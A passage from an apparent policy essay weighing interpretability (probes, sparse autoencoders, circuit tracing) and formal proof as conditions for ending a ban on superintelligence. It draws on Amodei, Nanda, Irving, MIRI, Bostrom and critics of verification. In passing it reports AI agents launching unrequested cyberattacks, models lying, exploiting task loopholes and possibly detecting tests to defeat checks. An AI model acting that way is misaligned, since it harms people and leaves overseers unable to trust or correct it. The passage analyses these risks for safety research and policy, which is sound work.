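Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. When he wrote, he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or by some point between 2030 and 2035. On those dates, such AI could arrive several years before there is a reliable way to diagnose its problems. Anthropic set itself an earlier goal, that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect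 most model problems". This is an aim rather than a forecast, and meeting it could still leave serious problems undetected.

Amodei favoured a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. He did not propose a ban, and he thought it made no sense to mandate scans of models "at least at this stage", because it was not clear what a law should ask companies to do. Hubinger had met the same problem two years earlier. Amodei also supported controls on exports of advanced chips to China, partly because democratic countries could use some of a one- or two-year lead to let interpretability mature. He doubted that any slowdown to address risk was possible, even among companies within democratic countries, but thought it "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence emerged that autonomous AI is dangerous.

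Amodei comes closest to proposing a release condition when he predicts that scans will probably become a key part of how his company, Anthropic, tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at AI Safety Level 4, a tier in its safety policy. Anthropic would then both set the test and judge the result. Amodei has a commercial interest in selling powerful models and in the tools for explaining them, and he says openly that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage in industries that have to explain their decisions.

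### Slowing down without an interpretability test

Amodei later came to favour a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he also conceded that developers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models.

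Training and technical progress would continue during the slowdown, but companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees would confirm that they had. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei expects the extra time to improve alignment with human values, interpretability, testing, and the quality of companies' operations. He therefore treats progress in interpretability as one purpose of the slowdown, not as the condition for ending it.

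His next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), comes somewhat closer to making interpretability a condition. Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposes five principles for legislation, none of which is an interpretability test: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing the frontier of AI. The speed limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the waiting period, but otherwise it would end on a fixed date, whether or not anyone understood the model better.

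Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, quotes another part of the plan in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Amodei raises the possibility of blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This has the same form as Hubinger's rule, with safety and security in place of understanding. A developer could perhaps offer interpretability results as evidence of an improvement, but the quoted words don't require this.

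Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with a wide margin of uncertainty, and he thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but in 2025 he bet that reliable scans of very advanced models were as much as ten years away. Amodei's two estimates can both be right if AI speeds up interpretability research, or if most of the reduction in risk comes from other safety work in the meantime. Someone who wanted to make interpretability a necessary condition could not rely on the second possibility, because the ban would last until the scans were ready.

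### What the methods examine

Interpretability researchers mostly study activations, the values a network calculates as it processes an input. Activations change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. In a language model, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for every word or part of a word in the text. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, so that a point lies further along the direction for "French" when the text is in French.

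This assumption helps because individual neurons are usually hard to interpret. Amodei recounts that early work on image models found some neurons with a clear meaning, such as one that detected cars. In language models, most neurons respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. Researchers explain this as superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

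### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact about the input, or about what the model is doing, from its activations. To build one, researchers collect examples with known labels, such as true and false statements. They run the model on each example, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. A common choice is

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

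Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the statement is true. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If h = (3, 1), w = (0.8, −0.4) and b = −1, the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, so p is about 0.73. The model under study does not change, and the researchers check the probe on examples they did not use to fit it.

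In a release decision, a probe would help answer a question that the examiner already knew to ask, such as whether the model's activations distinguish statements it treats as false from those it treats as true. Probes also need little enough computation to run while a model is in use, so a licence could require the developer to monitor every request with a probe for, say, signs of a cyberattack. The developer would have to choose an alarm threshold. If a probe wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless requests and the model handled a million requests a day, staff would have about 1,000 false alarms to review daily. A higher threshold would reduce this number but let more real attacks through.

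A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. Researchers can easily label false statements, but they have few confirmed examples of a model that pursues hidden aims, so they have to use artificial ones. A probe may also pick up something that accompanies the concept, such as an unusual topic or style of writing. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. Researchers need further experiments to establish whether the model uses it.

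### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for concepts without deciding in advance what they are. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to encode its input in another form and then rebuild the input from that form. Here the input is a list of activations x, and the autoencoder approximates it as a sum of learned features:

x ≈ x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Each dᵢ is a direction in the space of activations, the number fᵢ indicates how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant list of numbers. The directions are the same for every input, while the strengths depend on x:

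fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ).

The number of features, m, is usually much larger than the number of activations, which gives the autoencoder room to separate concepts that share neurons. Training chooses the directions, weights and constants to minimise, over a large number of inputs,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is a penalty that makes most of the strengths zero for any one input, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Researchers also fix the length of each direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Other versions of the method limit the number of active features directly.

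An example with two neurons and three features shows why the penalty is needed. Let the feature directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), which are equally spaced and sum to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 also give (2, 0), so the activations alone do not determine which combination is correct. The penalty favours the first combination because its total strength is 2 rather than 5. The method therefore assumes that a model uses few of its concepts at any one time. Where that assumption fails, the autoencoder may give a simple but incorrect account.

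Researchers cannot read a feature's meaning from the formula, so they look at the inputs that activate it most and suggest a label. They now often have a language model do this because there are so many features. Anthropic found more than 30 million in one medium-sized model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Some features are subtle, such as one for literally or figuratively hedging or hesitating. Researchers can test a label by changing the feature's strength. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

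An examiner could use such features as an inventory, and the developer might have to list, before release, every feature connected with, for example, deceiving users or making weapons, and report when each became active. This could reveal a problem that nobody thought to build a probe for. The examiner would also want to know the rebuilding error, because the part of x that the features do not account for may contain computation that nobody has examined.

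### Circuit tracing

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from its input to its output. Researchers use circuit tracing to find out which features influence which others during a particular computation. A typical analysis has five steps:

1. Run the model on one prompt and record its activations.
2. Rewrite the work of each layer in terms of features, often with a trained substitute that imitates the layer.
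3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. A contribution is roughly the feature's strength multiplied by the strength of its connection.
4. Discard the small contributions, which leaves a diagram of the main steps.
5. Change a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin. The model therefore reaches the answer through an intermediate step rather than from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. If this diagram is right, replacing the Texas feature with the one for California should make the model answer Sacramento. The last step of the method tests such predictions, which is why a circuit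 can be stronger evidence than a probe about what causes a model's behaviour.

Circuits would show an examiner why a model made a particular decision. Suppose a model refuses to help with a cyberattack during a test. The examiner could trace the refusal through the features to see whether it depends on one that represents "this is a test", then switch that feature off and ask again. If the model now agreed to help, its refusal would have depended on detecting the test. Circuit tracing also suits Hubinger's idea of explaining each failure after it happens, since investigators would have a specific event to study. It is less suited to his demand for worst-case guarantees, because each diagram describes one prompt. In 2025, Amodei reported that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, all by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

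### Putting internal states into words

An early way to describe activations with a language model was to label the features of an autoencoder one at a time. In newer methods, researchers give the language model the activations themselves and ask it to describe in ordinary sentences what they represent.

One way to describe a model's activations in words is to copy them from one run into another, at a point where the prompt calls for a description. The model continues the text as if it had calculated those activations itself, and the continuation serves as the description. Another approach trains a language model on many sets of activations, each paired with a question and its correct answer. Researchers must already know these answers, perhaps because they know what text the original model was processing. After training, an examiner can ask about new activations in plain language, such as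 "Does the model expect somebody to check this answer?" Researchers can also train one model to describe the activations and another to rebuild them from the description alone. If the rebuilt activations are far from the originals, the description has left something out.

These methods would make it easier for non-specialists to take part in a release decision. An official could ask an open question and read the answer, without first choosing a feature or collecting labelled examples. However, the describing model may produce a plausible answer that has little to do with the activations, for instance by guessing their contents from the subject of the text. One check is to give another model only the text and compare the two descriptions. If they agree, the activations may have added nothing. An examiner would still need to confirm an alarming description, for example by changing the activations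 and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied.

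## The case against making either tool the condition

Supporters of proof and of interpretability rely mainly on one kind of evidence to decide when a ban on advanced AI ends. Other researchers who take the dangers just as seriously disagree. Some expect every method to remain unreliable, so they would combine many of them. Others would keep the ban until a whole field of research had matured, or until people had become more intelligent. Critics of long bans point out that people go on dying of disease during the ban, and that nobody may ever meet the condition for ending it.

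### Many imperfect checks

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that his field offered the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In 2025 he gave up that view, concluding that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour would become highly reliable against superintelligence without a major breakthrough. By highly reliable he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, though his argument does not depend on the exact figure. One of his reasons is that it is hard to show that a model contains no deception. He also doubts that anyone can be very confident about a complex property of a complex system in unpredictable situations, which would apply to many proofs about the outside world too.

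Nanda would still use interpretability as one check in a portfolio. Researchers can also have a second model read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can edit that reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it, ask many copies of the model the same question and look for contradictions, or set traps to expose a dangerous model. Interpretability is worth including because it tends to fail for different reasons from the other checks.

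A simple calculation shows how much depends on those different reasons. Suppose that each check misses a dangerous model one time in five. If the misses are independent, three checks all miss it 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent of the time, and five checks miss it about 0.03 per cent of the time, which is better than Nanda's standard. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that the model can defeat every check at once, perhaps because it recognises any kind of examination. The chance that three checks miss it becomes

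0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8 per cent,

and no number of further checks can bring it below 5 per cent.

On this view, a release condition should not name a single tool. If passing that tool's test is necessary, the condition may block a system for which all the other evidence is good, and if passing is sufficient, the authority ignores warnings from the other checks. But Nanda does not claim that a portfolio would make superintelligence safe to release. He sees three options: not building it, relying on less capable AI systems to research better methods, or deploying it without fully reliable safeguards and accepting the risk. His portfolio is mainly for the powerful systems that come before superintelligence. He also says he cannot predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might discover, so his pessimism is limited to methods that people develop at the present pace.

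Geoffrey Irving reached a similar assessment in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and then co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that studies how to align superintelligence. He describes the leading companies' plans as a mixture of character training, which tries to give a model good general dispositions; scalable oversight, in which models help to supervise models; and close monitoring, including some interpretability. He thinks the mixture could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

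Irving mainly worries that all the evidence comes from models weaker than superintelligence. He recalls Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022, which had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after its developers also trained it to write poetry. Later models may carry good behaviour into new areas more reliably, but Irving would not depend on it. Developers who fail to make a model capable can see that it is weak and try again, whereas a serious alignment failure in a superintelligent model might leave nobody able to try again.

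Irving also describes how checks could fail together. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, ran experiments in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who did not know it. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a flaw neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that the argument was wrong somewhere. Irving expects the same problem in any scheme that relies on AI systems to explain or criticise each other's work, and he knows of no good solution. If a portfolio included several checks of this sort, they could all fail for the same reason.

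Resolution therefore spreads its effort across several areas of theory, such as learning theory, complexity theory and scalable oversight. Its first list includes neither interpretability nor the formal verification of AI systems. According to Reed (2026), who conducted the interview, the organisation does not necessarily aim for a complete proof of safety. It might instead show that one family of training methods works where another fails. A proof that a method cannot work could justify slowing down, and so give a reason to keep a limit in place. Irving does not want to wait for such a result and says the right time to slow down is now.

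Supporters of interpretability can accept most of this, and Hubinger already wants to keep behavioural tests. Those supporters would add that deception could defeat every test of outputs at once, so a portfolio needs at least one check of a different kind, and an authority could require that check without treating it as sufficient. Tegmark and Omohundro would reply that a malicious AGI will search for the one gap that all the layers share. Irving gives supporters of proof some encouragement, because he expects AI to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can verify the answer, such as proofs. But he is talking about theorems on simplified mathematical models of AI, and such theorems fall far short of certifying a particular system.

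### The conditions in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has no single test for ending its halt. Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate, but suggest that the conditions may include:

- a strong field of alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, with a record over years of solving problems in alignment
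- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- an AI development project under global monitoring that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders could add requirements about unemployment, the concentration of power or geopolitical stability. A perfect proof or scan of one system would help meet the first two conditions but none of the others. Someone could still steal the system, or its owner could use it to dominate everyone else. Scher and colleagues also doubt that researchers are close to solving alignment, since developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers try to block, and the models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks.

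Requiring a record over years guards against a method that succeeded by luck. A method that fails on one problem in ten would still solve 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time, and the chance falls below 5 per cent only at 29 in a row. However, researchers would have to compile the record on systems weaker than the one they want to release, which is the weakness that worries Irving.

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they would plan for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They also reject the idea that AI could do the research quickly. Early AGI may not be able to solve the problem, and more capable AGI is more dangerous to use. Using AGI this way would also require it to be already aligned or controlled well enough to do useful work, and they think both are unlikely.

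This last objection is weaker against formal proof, because the AI that writes a proof need not be trustworthy. But it must be capable enough to find the proof, and the draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models near the frontier had already slightly exceeded. A ban could therefore forbid the systems that Tegmark and Omohundro rely on to meet its release condition. They might answer that existing models can already write some verified code and that specialised provers would not need to be generally intelligent.

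Supporters of either tool can also object that MIRI's conditions are vague. Nobody has said how strong a field must be or whose agreement makes a consensus, so officials could end the halt early or keep it forever if they wanted to. Scientists would also need evidence on which to agree, and much of the record that Scher and colleagues want could consist of hidden faults that interpretability had exposed or proofs that had held up in use.

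### Partial understanding

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a more hostile argument in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allow that studying existing language models might help people design AI deliberately instead of growing it through training. But they expect that long before anyone understood the models fully, researchers would understand enough to build much more efficient AI, though not enough to align it.

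Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the understanding needed to make AI markedly more efficient comes well before the understanding needed to align it. This is plausible because an engineer can save computation by finding one wasteful part of a network, whereas someone who wants to rule out hidden aims has to understand nearly all of it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a ban that ends when developers understand their models would direct money and talent towards research that makes AI more dangerous before it helps anyone align it. The risk would be greatest after researchers can make AI markedly more efficient but before they can align it, and the ban might break down during that period.

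They state this as an expectation and give no example of an interpretability finding that made models much cheaper. Supporters of interpretability could point out that AI has become far more efficient while its developers understood very little of what happens inside it. Trial and error seems to have been enough, so interpretability might add little to gains that would come anyway. A ban would weaken this argument, because it would prevent most of the trial and error. Permitted research on existing models could then become one of the main remaining sources of ideas for improving efficiency, and an authority might have to confine the work to secure laboratories and control what they published.

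The plan to replace networks with verified code has a similar weakness, because an algorithm extracted from a network but not yet proved safe might run on much less hardware than the original. Tegmark and Omohundro could answer that their chips would not run it without a proof, but that protection works only where such chips have replaced ordinary ones.

### How a limit on computing power weakens

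Efficiency matters because most proposals enforce a ban by limiting computation. The MIRI draft prohibits new training above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. But the computation needed for a given capability has been falling. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it drops threefold each year. If a system needs N operations today, the cap is C and the requirement falls by a factor of k each year, the system comes within the cap after

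t = ln(N / C) / ln k years.

With k = 3, a system that needs 10²⁷ operations today would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ after 6.3 years. To hold capability steady, the authority would have to lower the cap to 10²² within about 4.2 years, so the prohibition would start at the level where the draft now only starts monitoring. The draft also bans groups of more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same rate, the equivalent limit would be a single chip after two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

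A tool that takes a long time to develop may therefore arrive after the limit has stopped working. Over the 5 to 10 years that Amodei allowed for reliable scans, a threefold yearly fall would cut the computation needed by a factor of 243 to about 59,000. That rate was estimated for a period when companies competed to improve their algorithms, and it may not hold under a ban. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself, which is roughly two years' progress. An approach other than deep learning might need far less computation from the start.

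MIRI's remedy is to restrict research as well as computation. The draft would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence, with exceptions for safe, specific uses such as self-driving cars. Its drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If the restrictions slowed the yearly fall from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, the system in the example would take about 38 years to fit under the cap instead of 6.3. Enforcement would never be perfect, and the drafters acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

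Tegmark and Omohundro can claim an advantage here, since a chip that runs only programs that come with a proof does not depend on a cap. Regulators would still have to find existing chips without such locks, as MIRI already plans to do, and each year fewer of those chips would be enough to build a dangerous system. Hubinger's rule also avoids the problem for companies that submit their models, because it sets the requirement by measured capability, however much computation the training used. It gives no protection against a project that never submits its models.

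### Waiting for smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a ban cannot last forever. They expect that researchers will eventually find efficient methods or that a rogue group will evade the ban, and they would dislike a permanent one because they want humanity's descendants to explore the stars. They propose using the time for biotechnology that greatly increases human intelligence. They think science depends too heavily on trial and error to handle a problem that it has to solve on the first attempt. They want researchers who would never predict that a project would finish on time and within budget unless it actually would.

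This exit makes release depend on the people who judge the AI instead of on the AI itself. Enhanced researchers might well use proofs and interpretability, but they would decide when there was enough evidence. Everyone else would have to trust a judgement they could not fully follow, which fits badly with the demand for public buy-in in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It would also be hard to test whether the researchers had become as careful as the plan requires, except by letting them try.

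The plan also needs a long ban. If enhancement worked only on embryos, the first researchers would need some 20 years to grow up. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of more than three billion in that time. Enhancing adults would be quicker, if it is possible, but the plan would still depend more heavily on restricting AI research than would a plan based on a technical tool that might mature within ten years. A supporter of interpretability would add that a government could fund both, and that waiting for cleverer people is a poor reason to delay work that ordinary people can do now.

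### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. Refusing surgery is not safe, and waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only for a limited time. He asks what date for superintelligence would be best for people alive today, assuming that a successful one would cure ageing.

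His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everybody. Launching gives more expected years if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

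Bostrom then allows the risk to fall as safety research advances. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. Expected years of life for a launch at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term counts the years before the launch, and the second the years after it, weighted by the chance of living to see the launch and surviving it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date. It also gives the level of risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile:

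p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

This level does not depend on the starting risk, so the calculation gives its own condition for release, that the risk has fallen to p*. The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column applies the formula for p*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Delay if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 99% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
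| None | None | None | None | None | Never launch | 97% |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

By Bostrom's reckoning, if safety improved by 10 per cent a year, people should accept a 19 per cent chance that everyone dies. Hardly anyone who proposes a ban would agree, mostly because Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. He notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be best when future people count, provided that the delay lowers the risk of extinction. He also warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

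Even within Bostrom's framework, the results are sensitive to how much people value later years. If they value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, the acceptable risk of an immediate launch falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. With the same discount, if the starting risk is 50 per cent and progress is 1 per cent a year, the best delay is 29 years instead of none. One reader objected online that the basic calculation would also approve a deal that killed 97 per cent of humanity at once and gave the survivors 1,400 years each. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. On Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally prefer an earlier launch, but Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

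### If nobody ever meets the condition

Under the same assumptions, suppose that a ban can end only when interpretability or proof has matured, and that the mature tool would cut the risk of a launch to 1 per cent. Suppose also that the tool has a 50 per cent chance of maturing after 20 years and otherwise never will. People alive today could then expect about 856 more years of life if the tool arrives and 40 if it does not, or 448 on average. An immediate launch would give them more expected years unless its risk exceeded 68 per cent. If the tool were certain to arrive, that threshold would be 39 per cent. With the 3 per cent discount, the two thresholds fall to about 37 and 30 per cent. Doubt about whether the tool will ever work therefore weakens the case for making it a necessary condition, by an amount that depends heavily on how much people value the distant future.

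Bostrom thinks a ban could become permanent without anyone choosing that outcome. Each time a launch date arrives, officials may prefer to wait a little longer, and those who later replace them may have their own reasons for delay. The danger is greatest under a strict international ban, because AI development could not continue elsewhere. He thinks a regulation that permits AGI once developers meet safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that in practice "it could be difficult to specify sensible criteria with enough precision". Hubinger and Amodei ran into the same difficulty with interpretability.

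He prefers a short pause at a late stage, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once AGI exists, researchers can study the real system and perhaps use it to speed up their work, so he expects rapid safety gains for some weeks or months, then slower ones. In most of his scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts months or a few years. MIRI wants to stop earlier, before anyone trains a dangerous system, because a finished model can do harm whenever somebody runs it, and governments would then have to control its use as well as its training. The disagreement is over whether people could keep a finished AGI contained while they studied it.

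Supporters of both tools can also cite Bostrom's numbers. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, raising safety progress from 10 to 50 per cent a year shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 3.9, so in his model research on proof or interpretability saves lives if it speeds up safety work. In another version, researchers test the system as its risk falls. The chance that it fails each test equals its current risk, so the tests separate terrible systems from tolerable ones but can hardly tell a 10 per cent risk from 20. Even these crude tests raise the expected value, because decision-makers can launch early when the system keeps passing and hold back when it fails. A reliable scan would be worth more, but to be useful in this way it has to inform a decision that also considers the harm of delay, and an absolute requirement does not allow that.

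A ban would also do less harm if it left useful AI in place. Irving expects current models to drive growth for years even if all new training stopped, because people have barely learned to use them. MIRI's draft keeps existing systems and specialised ones legal, and those systems might speed up medical research. Bostrom himself calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they might sensibly wait 50 years for a launch, with no greater risk of dying in that time than they now face in less than ten years. He does not expect AI short of AGI to bring such a change quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach most of the world.

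## Whether a proof can reach the world the AI acts in

Some critics doubt that formal verification could ever justify ending a ban. They point to the difficulty of producing proofs and the size of AI models, but they also argue that even an easily produced proof would give too little assurance, because it would concern a mathematical description while the AI acts in the world. Other critics cite theorems showing that no general method can separate safe programs from unsafe ones.

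### A storm outside the model

The certificate for the reservoir shows that the level never passes 85 if water flows in at no more than 5 units an hour. Suppose a storm brings 12 units an hour. If the level is 70 at an hourly check, the controller leaves the gate closed, and an hour later the level is 82. The gate then opens and releases 8 units an hour, but the level keeps rising by 4 units an hour. It passes 85 after 45 minutes, and the reservoir overflows four and a half hours after the gate opened. The proof is still correct, because it covered only inflows of 5 or less.

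An engineer could widen the world model. If it allowed any inflow up to 8, the controller would have to open the gate at 77 instead of 80, because the level could rise by 8 before the next check. The reservoir would lose 3 units of useful storage. If the model allowed 12, no controller could be certified, because the open gate releases only 8. The builders would then need a bigger gate, or evidence from rainfall records that such a storm is very unlikely. A regulator who accepts the narrow model risks approving an unsafe controller, but requiring the model that allows 12 would mean refusing every controller for this reservoir, including some that would have worked for a century.

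### Dickson's five limitations

In 2024 Andrew Dickson described five limitations that he expects will prevent proofs from defending against the most serious AI threats in the near term. The first is that proofs apply to symbols rather than physical things. Engineers used a verification tool to show that internal faults would not cause the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or the effects of a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. Removing that share would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40. He concludes that proofs will cover, at best, rough approximations of how an AI behaves in the physical world, and only over short periods.

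Many important threats are also too complex to model. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger. A proof that the chatbot will not misinform anyone would need a model of readers whom nobody can identify in advance, and a definition of misinformation that covers true statements taken out of context.

A good model would still need data about the starting state of whatever it models. Scientists at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain in 2024, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, not counting any simulation of what the brain would do next.

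Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to remove such obstacles. Dickson agrees that AI will help people find proofs, but he thinks the hardest work is the modelling and specification that come first. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on that work, and he doubts that even thousands of times more experts of the same ability would change much. He therefore expects only superintelligence to help decisively. This is a guess about how much science is limited by labour rather than by experiments, and it may be wrong. If it is right, a ban on superintelligence would forbid the AI needed to meet the conditions for lifting the ban.

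Dickson's fifth point is that anyone who receives a proof has to know that it describes the actual machine they are dealing with. The machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell which system is answering. Relying on proofs about real systems would therefore require continuous and intrusive inspection, which companies may resist.

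### Moving the problem around

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, wants formal verification to be among the methods for making AI safe, but he argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that its supporters claim too much. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification of what a system does, the program that does it, and reality. Errors can enter at each step from one to the next.

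Rounding is one source of error. Computers store a network's weights to limited precision, so a proof that treats them as exact numbers describes a different network from the one that runs. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1. Researchers can include the rounding in a proof, but that makes the proof harder.

His main objection is to the world model. A developer who proves that a system is safe relative to a model still has to persuade everyone that the model is accurate enough. He thinks this only shifts the problem from the system to the model, and that the developer would do better to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that others can challenge a written world model. That is fair, but the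 judgement about the world then still comes from people and evidence, and the proof adds nothing to it.

### What a proof about biological harm would require

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that their products are safe. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". By his account, scientists do not know the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA, and an exact prediction would take quantum chemistry.

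Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person is to simulate the virus and the body together for years. In 2022 researchers simulated one very simple cell, of about two billion atoms, for 20 minutes. A human body has around 36 trillion cells. Even if each needed no more computation than that simple one, simulating one body for a year would take about 10¹⁸ times as much as the 2022 simulation.

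Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI framework, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She would ask a much easier question, whether the virus can get into a human cell at all. A computer would model how each protein the virus codes for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a tiny patch of the cell's membrane. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells displayed 5,000, there would be 150,000 pairs to check. If none of them let the virus in, it could not infect anyone. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

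Ammann's question is much easier to answer than Dickson's, but it leaves out some kinds of threat. Herpesviruses use several proteins together to enter a cell, so checking pairs would not be enough. The test also doesn't cover genes for toxins that bacteria could produce, or viruses that attack crops. Ammann presents the scheme as an illustration and accepts that it is too hard for current methods. An even easier specification, which Tegmark and Omohundro also mention, is that the machine cannot make certain listed pathogens. Engineers could probably prove that, but a new pathogen would not be on the list. In biology, then, the specifications people can hope to prove soon rule out the least harm.

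### Bugs in verified systems

Verified software offers some evidence of how large these gaps are in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three programs that run across several computers and keep their data consistent. Each had a machine-checked proof and between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. The researchers read the code and specifications, fed the programs faulty network traffic and files, and checked each program for bugs found in the others. They found 16 bugs, all outside the protocols that the proofs covered.

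| System | In the specification | In the verification tools | In the shim layer | In the verified protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
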